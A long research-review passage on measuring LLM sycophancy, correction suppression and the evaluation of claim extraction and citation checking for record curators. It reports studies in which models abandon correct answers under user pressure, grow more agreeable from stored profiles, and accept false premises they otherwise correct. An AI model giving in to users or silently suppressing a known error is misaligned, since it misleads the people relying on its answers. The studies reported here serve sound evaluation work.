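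Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much the result depends on the design of the test. They replayed a question, an answer and one line from the user, then asked the model for a new answer. The control was the same but without the user's line. They did this about 760,000 times with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On moral questions, how often a model gave in to an opposing opinion did not predict how often it gave in to an objection. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often after the opinion and 22 points more often after the objection. Someone who tests only one kind of pressure could therefore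 choose the wrong model.

The result also depends on the mix of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 26 points on average, but by 92 points on the ten questions where its repeated answers were most divided. Curators mostly need help with difficult comparisons, so a test of easy questions would greatly understate the problem. The answer format can also add bias. When the models could reply only yes or no, pressure often moved them towards "no" whichever way Huang and Zhang phrased the question, so a yes/no test should include both phrasings.

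An arithmetic test showed that a flip rate alone does not distinguish a model that corrects its mistakes from one that gives in to the user. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Four of the six polite lines raised the share of its replies with visible working from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 85% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

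### When changing an answer is reasonable

Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that "sycophancy" describes behaviour intended to gain human approval, yet none of the evaluations they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. They also note that asking a model "Are you sure?" can't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. They recommend plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", unless researchers have measured human perception.

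Shapira and colleagues, who regard sycophancy as a failure of in-context updating, tested whether the user's approval matters. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim influenced the answers about equally in the two cases. This suggests that models can go along with a false claim even when the user won't see the answer. It doesn't rule out preference training as a cause, because training could create a general habit of agreement that persists when there is no user to please.

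Their comparison of two Claude models shows why a low sycophancy score can be misleading. Half of the suggestions in this experiment were wrong, and half would have corrected a mistake:

| | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts the same suggestion from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from reliable sources. Neither model distinguished sharply between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 6 points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow reliable sources.

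Shapira and colleagues then looked inside two small open models for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and following reliable sources. They estimated which parameters most supported sycophantic answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 out of billions to zero. The models became less sycophantic on new questions and their general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the selected parameters were the same. For comparison, repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviors therefore seem to share part of their mechanism.

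This evidence is persuasive when the user makes a claim, since a claim is at least some information. Giving in to "I don't think that's right" is harder to describe as updating, because the objection gives no reason or alternative. The training results support this distinction, since following claims appeared in pretraining and, in Yao and colleagues' models, giving in to bare objections mostly came later. Yao and colleagues also found that some models responded well in some respects, such as keeping firmly held answers under a bare objection or giving more weight to credible sources. No model did everything well, but they saw no evident reason why one couldn't.

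A curator who tests whether a model resists unfounded objections also needs to test whether it accepts valid corrections. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the first test, but would fail to update when a source publishes a correction.

### Stored user profiles

Many chatbots store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have access to views the user hasn't stated in the current one. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, who sent about 90 queries each on average, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. They then compared five models' answers with and without access to these conversations.

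The earlier conversations made four of the five models more agreeable when giving personal advice. A condensed profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after reading invented conversations that contained nothing about the user, so the amount of text may matter as well as its content. Models mirrored a user's political views only when they could infer those views, and participants said the models inferred them correctly about half the time.

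The study tested personal advice and political explanations, not the extraction of claims from documents, and its models are from 2025. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) evaluated three popular memory systems, which save snippets of past conversations and add relevant ones to new prompts, and found that these systems may increase sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used invented users to separate the effect of a matching profile from the effect of a conversation history full of personal views.

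Curators should turn memory off during both testing and curation. If one colleague's stored profile mentions a campaign against lead pipes and another's doesn't, the same prompt could produce different records.

### Correction suppression

A model may also fail to correct an error when nobody has expressed an opinion about it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 300 false premises, such as the claim that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008 (it launched in 2012). Claude Opus 4.6 generated the premises, and the researchers reviewed each one. The premises cover 21 subjects and seven types of error, including wrong dates, invented events and false attributions.

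Each model first received a short request containing only the premise, such as a request to describe the features of the Model S when it launched in 2008. It then received the same request inside a routine task, with some background ("I'm writing a literature review"), a format or length, and an instruction that discouraged extra comment. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date in the short version but wrote confidently about the car's 2008 debut in the longer one.

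The suppression rate is the share of premises that a model corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside a task:

| | Corrected alone, of 300 | Of these, accepted inside a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 289 | 259 | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 281 | 236 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 240 | 199 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 276 | 224 | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 289 | 137 | 47.4% |
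| Qwen3.5-9B | 291 | 134 | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 297 | 92 | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 296 | 57 | 19.3% |

These rates overstate how often a model would accept a false premise in a single request, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise and counted the premise as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of them. A model with an independent 20% chance of accepting a premise on each try would have an 89% chance of accepting it at least once in ten tries. A separate experiment with one combined condition is a better guide to single requests. In it, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the premises, DeepSeek 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 4%.

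The wording that discouraged comment was a major cause. With only a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. Adding an instruction to leave out extra explanations raised this to 18%, and telling the model that it didn't need to verify the basics raised it to 61%. When the user demanded a statement of fact without caveats, it reached 90%. A user who demands this has arguably asked the model not to mention the error. But curators often give milder instructions, such as "return only the completed table", which could have a similar effect.

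Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the replies. This is a smaller concern because the judge received a description of each error and only had to check whether the reply addressed it. On 200 replies, it agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time about whether the tested model had corrected the error.

### Does the model still register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the error but doesn't act on it. They examined 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states for the false claims were almost identical in both settings, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The model also gave the words of the claims similarly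 low probabilities in both settings (the correlation was 0.96).

This shows that the task didn't change how the model represented the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the claim as false, because the words were the same in both prompts and a true claim might look just as similar across them. An unusual true statement can also be surprising.

Attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of the text, suggests where the two cases diverge. Inside a task, the false claim received only about 60% as much attention in the early layers, but more than twice as much in the late ones. By the middle layers, the model's hidden states already differed clearly between runs that ended in correction and runs that ended in acceptance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the late attention comes after the kind of response is determined.

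They tested this by intervening. Correction Direction Steering uses 30 separate pairs of prompts that lead to a correction and to an acceptance. It averages the difference between their hidden states at one layer, scales the result to length 1, and adds it to the model's state as it writes:

new state = old state + α × correction direction

Adding the direction at layer 11 of Qwen3.5-9B, with α set to 10, corrected 58.2% of the 134 errors. In a test on 20 cases, the learned direction corrected 50% and a random one 10%, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the model. This is the best evidence that the failure happens when the model selects its response.

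The 58.2% includes replies that expressed some doubt but then carried on as if the claim were true. The steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. Under a stricter definition of a correction, the share rose from 39.6% to 53.7% on LLaMA3.1-8B.

An alternative, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, treats them as the false claim, and strengthens their representation in the final layer. It corrected 32.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's errors without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score. Both methods require access to the model's internal states, so a curator can't use them on a closed model such as GPT-5.1. The reported results don't show how often a steered model would wrongly reject a true claim.

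### Keeping a false claim while recording the doubt

Correcting an error can itself damage a record. A model that changed the newspaper's "a third of wells" to 30% would be attributing to the newspaper something it didn't print. The record should therefore keep the claim as printed and have a separate field for doubts:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A third of wells are unsafe |
| Stated by | The newspaper, citing the water agency |
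| Doubt | The agency reported 12 of 40 wells, which is 30%, and described them as above the legal limit, not as unsafe |
| Basis for the doubt | The agency's March report |

The last field matters because a model may also raise doubts from memory, and those doubts need checking before anyone relies on them. The prompt should require an entry in the doubt field but accept "none found", so that completing the table no longer means leaving out the error.

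To measure suppression, a curator can plant one error in each of 50 documents and leave another 50 unchanged. The model extracts the claims from all 100 documents and, in separate conversations, answers a direct question about each planted error. If it recognises 45 errors when asked but recorded doubts about 27 of those during extraction, the suppression rate is 18 out of 45, or 40%. The curator can use the unchanged documents to measure how often the model raises doubts without cause. The curator should also check that the claim field still contains the planted error, because a model that silently corrects it has not extracted the claim faithfully.

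### A paired test on the wells

The same three documents can show whether a curator's expectations affect the model. The neutral prompt asks whether the university's result (C) confirms the agency's (A), conflicts with it, or concerns different wells, and allows "cannot be determined". The last answer is correct, because the documents don't show which wells the university team tested. The other versions each add one thing:

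| Version | Addition to the neutral prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "One possible answer is that C confirms A." | Cannot be determined |
| Hint of agreement | "I expect that C confirms A." | Cannot be determined |
| Hint of conflict | "I expect that C conflicts with A." | Cannot be determined |
| New evidence | The university's list of wells, which includes none of the agency's | Concerns different wells |

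Each version needs several runs in new conversations, with memory off. A single example can't give a reliable rate, so the curator should write similar versions for about 50 sets of documents with varied correct answers. Some hints should be right, or a model could score well by always rejecting them.

Suppose the model gets 40 of the 50 right with the neutral prompt, 37 when the prompt mentions a wrong answer, and 28 when the prompt says the curator expects that wrong answer. The total drop is 12 correct answers, but three of those are lost when the wrong answer is only mentioned, so nine is the better estimate of the effect of the curator's opinion. If the model also switches to the correct answer in 45 of the 50 cases with new evidence, it responds to evidence but is too easily swayed by the curator's opinion. If it switches in only 15, ignoring evidence is the more serious problem, and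 making the model more resistant to hints could make that worse.

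## Evaluating claim extraction

A model can compare the university's result with the water agency's only if both claims were recorded intact. If a model extracts "12 of 40 wells" as "12 wells", every later comparison uses a number that means very little without the total.

### What a good extracted claim contains

The source must entail the extracted claim, and someone who hasn't seen the source must be able to understand the claim. The claim should also make one checkable point, name whoever made the statement, and keep any doubt expressed in the source. *Decontextualization* means rewriting a claim so that it can be understood on its own, such as by replacing "they" with "the university team".

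Suppose the university's report also says that corroded pump fittings may be the cause of the high lead levels. The three documents then contain four claims, which the table shows extracted well and badly:

| Good extraction | Bad extraction | Problem with the bad version |
|---|---|---|
| In March, the water agency reported lead above the legal limit in 12 of 40 wells. | (The same) | None |
| A newspaper, citing the agency, said that a third of wells are unsafe. | A third of wells are unsafe. | No speaker |
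| In June, a university team reported that 9 of 60 wells exceeded a lead limit stricter than the legal one. | In June, a university team reported that 9 of 60 wells exceeded the legal limit for lead. | Not entailed by the source |
| The university team said that corroded pump fittings may be the cause of the high lead levels. | Corroded pump fittings cause the high lead levels. | No speaker, and "may" is gone |
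| | It is stricter. | Unclear what "it" is |

The documents contain four claims. The good version returns exactly those four, so its precision and recall are both 100%. The bad version returns five claims, of which one is correct, so its precision is 20% (one of five) and its recall is 25% (one of four). The scores also depend on the grading rules. If the rules didn't require a claim to name its speaker, "A third of wells are unsafe" would count as correct, because the newspaper did print it. The bad version's precision would then be 40% and its recall 50%.

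Some published prompts would cause the errors in the bad version. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) splits an answer into claims using a prompt that tells the model to leave out hedges and citations. That is reasonable for checking only whether retrieved text supports the answer, but a curator who borrowed the prompt could lose both the word "may" and who made the claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found a similar loss in AI memory systems when a model condenses text into stored facts.

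It can be hard to tell whether a claim makes one point. The annotation rules in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) separate complete facts from those that are incomplete (lacking essential context) or compound (containing several distinct claims). Under these rules, "if X, then Y" is a single claim, because splitting it would remove the condition.

### From FActScore to current practice

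Much of today's practice goes back to *FActScore* (2023), a method for checking long answers written by a model. A sentence can be partly true, so FActScore splits the answer into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and calculates:

FActScore = atomic facts that the knowledge source supports / all atomic facts in the answer

ChatGPT scored only 58% on FActScore at the time. According to the abstract of *FActScore*, an automated version of the metric came within two percentage points of the human result, and the researchers used it to score 6,500 texts that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

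The score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. A curator's material often violates all three. In the wells example, the newspaper's figure overlaps with the agency's, and the share of wells above the limit matters more than the month of the report.

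Later work pays more attention to how well sentences are split into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim contain at most one assertion, that the claims together cover the original sentence and every entity in it, and that no two claims be near-duplicates. It also gives every model the same prompt, because earlier comparisons used different prompts for different models, which created gaps of up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other comparisons of models as extractors should also use one prompt for all models.

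### How Claimify works

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extraction method from Microsoft Research. Claimify takes a question and a long answer, divides the answer into sentences, and processes each sentence in three stages. At each stage, a language model receives the sentence, the question and some of the surrounding text.

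In the first stage, selection, the model keeps only verifiable content. It discards sentences that have none, such as general advice. If a sentence mixes verifiable content with opinion, the model rewrites it without the opinion.

In the second stage, disambiguation, the model checks a sentence for two kinds of ambiguity. One is unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year", where the reader may not know who "they" are, which policy is meant or which year is next. The other is grammatical. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. The model then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the context. If the context shows that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, they probably would,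 and the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. If the context only describes both companies as environmental pioneers, the model labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.

The third stage, decomposition, turns the clarified sentence into separate claims that make sense on their own. The model adds implied context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". In a record, the brackets show a reviewer which words the model inferred.

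An invented example is the sentence "Worryingly, they found 9 of 60 wells above a stricter limit." Selection removes "worryingly". Disambiguation replaces "they" with "the university team", a phrase from the previous sentence. Decomposition might then return "The university team found 9 of 60 wells above a stricter limit [for lead]".

Claimify discarded at most 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous with any of the three models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried. Discarding such sentences is sensible for fact-checking, where a misread claim produces a wrong verdict. A curator would do better to keep them and mark them as ambiguous, since the record would otherwise not show that the source addressed the subject.

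### Measuring entailment, coverage and decontextualization

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Another model judged whether each source sentence, with its context, entailed the claims extracted from it. The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with this judge on five.

Coverage measures whether the extracted claims include the verifiable parts of a sentence and exclude the rest. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements: that the flag is iconic, which isn't verifiable, and the numbers of stars and stripes, which are. If one method extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another extracts the two numbers, scoring each element gives the first method two omissions and one unwanted inclusion, and the second no errors. A test that checked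 only whether each method had found a claim in the sentence would rate them equally.

People often disagree about how much context a decontextualized claim needs, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context matters. Suppose John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations". A model writes a version with all the available context. Software then searches the web for evidence on both versions, and a model judges whether the evidence supports each one. If a search on the short claim finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI, the short claim may fail while the full one passes, which shows that the short claim left out important context. A claim also scores worse if both versions pass but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the full one, for example because it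 is about a different John Smith.

The table compares Claimify with three other extraction methods, all using GPT-4o. The coverage score is the average of the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Method | Claims entailed | Verifiable elements captured | Coverage score | Passed the context test (Google) |
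|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful, but it missed 44% of the verifiable content. DnD captured the most verifiable content, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the source. On the context test, the methods differed by only about two points, and Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant when Bing replaced Google.

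Claimify's large lead in coverage depends partly on how coverage is defined. A method scores higher if it leaves out unverifiable content, which is the purpose of Claimify's first stage, selection. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed the selection stage, Claimify's coverage score fell to 54.4%, below all three competitors. Removing disambiguation lowered it only to 75.9%. A curator who wants to record recommendations as well as facts would need a different definition of coverage.

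Claimify also doesn't reliably detect missing dates. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so Claimify may extract it without specifying the time period. That would be a serious gap in a record that compares a March report with a June one. In addition, the test material consisted of AI-written answers, which tend to be more orderly than reports and news articles.

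### How finely to split

Splitting claims more finely can change both precision and recall although the extracted information stays the same. Take only the agency's and the university's results from the bad extraction above. The first is correct and the second names the wrong limit, so precision and recall are both one in two, or 50%. Now split the same content:

| Claim in the reference set | Model's version |
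|---|---|
| The agency published its results in March. | Correct |
| The agency tested 40 wells. | Correct |
| 12 of the agency's 40 wells exceeded the legal limit for lead. | Correct |
| The university team published its results in June. | Correct |
| The university team tested 60 wells. | Correct |
| 9 of the team's 60 wells exceeded the limit it applied. | Wrong: "exceeded the legal limit" |
| The team's limit was stricter than the legal one. | Missing |

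The model now returns six claims, five of them correct, so its precision is 83%. It captures five of the seven claims in the reference set, so its recall is 71%. The error about the limit is just as damaging as before, but it affects the scores less because they now also count easy claims about dates and totals.

There is also no clear point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They therefore don't evaluate how finely claims are split, and they cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking.

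Claims can also be too coarse. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to mark a claim with several parts as supported when the evidence covered only some of them. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that requiring evidence for every part can lower recall, because a sound claim fails if one inessential part is hard to verify.

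Researchers give models conflicting instructions about how finely to divide a text into claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) prompts the model for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented" and keeps a list of objects together if the same statement applies to all of them. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) suggests 8 to 15 claims, with fewer for thin texts and up to 20 for rich ones. *EvoTrustRAG* splits a statement when its parts could receive different verdicts, which is the most useful rule for a curator. Under this rule, "12 of 40 wells" stays whole, while "the agency tested 40 wells and closed 12" becomes two claims.

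Even when models read the same text, they return different numbers of claims. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had six models extract claims from the same Arabic articles. Gemma-27b averaged about 14 claims per article and GPT-4o about 22, and GPT-4o's count for a single article ranged from 9 to 72. The researchers used the claims to measure how much of each article a summary preserved:

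completeness = claims that the summary supports / claims extracted from the article

Average completeness was 0.29 when Gemma extracted the claims and judged the summaries, but 0.14 when GPT-4o did. Alotaibi and colleagues warn that the difference in claim counts affects these scores, and advise comparing summaries only when the same model extracted the claims. The other four models averaged between 15.7 and 15.9 claims, yet their completeness scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so claim counts can't explain all of the variation. These models must have differed in which claims they extracted or in how leniently they judged the summaries.

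A longer list of extracted claims can be more complete without being much less precise. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, one method returned 739 claims and another, based on Gemma, returned 2,464. Both had a precision of about 0.87, but recall was 0.54 for the shorter list and 0.76 for the longer one. The Gemma-based method's claims scored only 0.33 out of 1 for being understandable on their own, so many would have needed rewriting before use.

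### Tests on real documents

Models are good at splitting short, clear texts into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 model-written answers. They found one factual error, 13 claims that needed more context and three missing claims. Scores are much lower for news articles and research papers, where the extractor must also identify who is speaking or which claims matter.

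*From Text to Triples* (Fadda, Motta et al., 2026) tested six models on 24 news articles about the war in Ukraine, in which experts had found 367 claims and identified the speaker of each. For each claim, the models had to return the speaker, a self-contained version of the statement, the type of quotation and the exact source sentence, which is close to what a curator needs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with precision and recall both at 77%. The small model gpt-oss-20b found 82% of the claims, but only 59% of what it returned was correct. Llama 4 Maverick had a precision of 71% but missed nearly half of the claims. Some of the false positives were factual statements not attributed to anyone in the article, which a curator might want to keep.

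The largest test of attribution covered here is *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026), from Santa Clara University. Trained students marked 645 sourced statements in 43 news articles, along with each source's type, name and title. (The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' March 2026 summary, *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, gives the total as 646.) They also marked the "source justification", the text that explains why the reporter included that source, such as a witness's connection to an event.

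Vincent and colleagues consider 80% accuracy on sourced statements a rough minimum for practical use. They say that only two of the 13 models reached it, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 80.0%, but their table also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet "Thinking" at 80.5%. The best score on source justification was 56.2%, by Claude 4 Sonnet. The models did much better on the type, name and title of a source, scoring between about 80% and 93%.

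The models handled direct quotations and phrases like "according to" well. But GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all missed a sentence that began "Several of them said", which reports the view of an unnamed group without quotation marks. Two of them also extracted nothing from a sentence in which an official "stressed" that she was speaking for herself, and the third returned a different sentence about her. When a model misses a statement, it also misses the source, so the record may leave out people whom reporters quote less formally.

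The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and Vincent and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off. The report lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as the next to test, but the March summary still has the original 13 scores. The results are therefore a better guide to which kinds of attribution lead to errors than to how often a current model fails. Newer models didn't always do better in the test. For example, GPT-5 found fewer sourced statements than GPT-4.1.

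Extracting claims from research papers is harder still, partly because people disagree about which claims are central. In *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) built CLAIM-BENCH by having four doctoral students mark the core claims in 100 AI papers, usually about three per paper, and link each claim to its evidence. Of six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at finding the claims, with an F1 of 0.59 (precision 0.62, recall 0.60). Finding the evidence was harder, and no model had an F1 above 0.47. Asking for claims first and evidence afterwards, instead of everything in one prompt, could more than quadruple the number of claim-evidence pairs a model returned, but it took much more computation.

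These precision figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because a paper contains far more than three claims. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports the same problem with another reference set that lists only central claims. In a manually checked sample of its model's apparent false positives, 78% were genuine claims. Low recall is harder to explain this way, since Claude missed about 40% of the few claims that the annotators considered central. But all six models in CLAIM-BENCH are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

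In April 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). It tested how well models classify ready-made claims, which people could easily mistake for a test of extraction. The models sorted each claim into one of six categories of truthfulness, including unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%, which is poor but well above the 17% expected from random guessing.

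When Abdurahaman and colleagues built the test, they tried to have AI systems write the claims, but the systems struggled to produce complex, high-quality ones, and the researchers had to correct much of the output. This finding is more relevant to extraction, but it is only indirect evidence, because writing claims for a test is a different task from extracting them for a record.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

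In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to find the names of language models in 61,077 abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the results and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. Most of the errors (83.3%) were names that GPT-4o had missed rather than invented.

The accuracy figure may be less impressive than it looks, because only 13.9% of the abstracts contained a qualifying name. If the 50 were a random sample and each abstract counted once, about seven would have contained a qualifying name, and a program that always answered "none" would have been right 86% of the time. The 83.3% may also be based on very few errors, since five out of six gives the same percentage.

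The same pattern appears in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements but left out 68 pieces of information that the experts included. It also added 51 correct details from the papers that the experts left out, so experts' answers can't be assumed to be complete either.

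A reviewer can check a wrong entry against the source, but a missing claim leaves no entry to check. To find it, the reviewer has to reread the document and work out what the record should contain, which means repeating the extraction. The remaining entries may also look complete. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that, when asked about an approach's main limitations, discussed its efficiency and complexity but left out the source paper's central point about exponential growth. The experts in that study considered subtle omissions potentially as harmful as major ones, because the answer still seems informative enough.

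Models that review the work of other models have the same difficulty. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models reviewing lists of acceptable answers detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The models also reported errors in error-free lists, so some of those detections were luck. After subtracting the false alarms, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra items and 9 for omissions, and the figure for omissions could be due to chance.

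The study also tested whether models are better at recognising items than listing them. Given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", the largest model had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list every word that fit. Reasoning before answering almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1, but these lists followed an explicit rule, and "every claim worth recording" is a much vaguer criterion.

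Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the problem in medical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, and tested whether a model judge with access to the transcript rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight kinds of judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. In an earlier study they cite, physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often, but only a quarter to a third of the time.

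Detection improved when Fox and colleagues changed the task. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The table gives results for single notes, where the judge had no intact version for comparison:

| Method | Notes with an omission detected | False alarms on complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
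| Separate check of each listed fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt's improvement doesn't come from listing alone, because that prompt ran with reasoning and the ordinary judges ran without it. The same prompt without reasoning had scored only 0.55 on the paired test. Even the best method missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. Both methods also failed when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

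A curator who wants to measure recall should have people list the claims in a sample of documents before they see the model's output, since reviewers who start from the model's list may overlook claims the model missed. The reviewers should then check the model's additional claims against the source and add any valid ones to the reference set. If the reviewers initially list 40 claims and the model returns 36 of them plus six others, its recall seems to be 90% and its precision 86%. If four of those six are valid claims that the reviewers overlooked, its recall is 40 of 44, or 91%, and its precision is 40 of 42, or 95%.

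## Checking that a source supports the claim attributed to it

A clear, self-contained claim is still a bad entry if the cited source doesn't support it. Citations fail in four main ways:

| Failure | Example from the wells record | Check | Is plain text matching enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | An "April update" that the water agency never published | Look up the identifier and title, then open the document | Mostly |
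| The source doesn't contain the claim | The agency's report, cited for "the agency closed the 12 wells" | Find the closest passage and judge whether it entails the claim | No |
| The source supports only a weaker claim | The university's report, cited for "corroded pump fittings caused the high lead levels" | Compare numbers, dates, scope and words such as "may" | Partly |
| The quotation is altered | "A third of all wells are unsafe", in quotation marks, credited to the newspaper | Search the source for the exact words | Yes |

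In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citations from 1,746 conference papers and asked six models to fill the gaps with real publications. They looked up each reference in a large database, first by DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) and then by title. They found 86.7% of the human authors' references, but only between 39.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the models'. Since about 13% of the human references were also missing, a failed lookup is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the reference was invented. A wrong DOI may also match a different real paper, so checking software should confirm that the DOI and the title lead to the same work.

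Sometimes a cited source exists but the checker can't open it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, does not treat a failed download as a contradiction and has a separate label for insufficient material. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts unverifiable references as unsupported. If 80 of 100 citations support their claims, 5 don't and 15 lead to paywalled documents, the support rate is 80% under *InsightRAG*'s rule and 94% if we leave out the paywalled documents. A curator should report the 15 separately.

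Overstated claims need a label between "supported" and "unsupported". *Dr.Credit* (2026) splits a claim into its factual parts and gives it 2 points if the sources directly support every part, including every important qualifier, 1 if they support only some, and 0 if they support none. *InsightRAG* also has a "partially supported" label, but its headline rate counts those claims as supported, which would hide the error about the pump fittings. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks in layers. The first layer checks only that a claim has a citation and that the cited document exists and is on topic, so an overstated claim passes it and can fail only at a later layer. A high score on this kind of check is not evidence that the sources support the claims.

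Software can catch an altered quotation by searching the source for the exact words, after standardizing line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software should search for each piece separately, and a person should read the omitted text. An exact match doesn't show who said the words. For example, if a newspaper article says in its own words that "a third of wells are unsafe", a record that credits the quotation to an agency is wrong.

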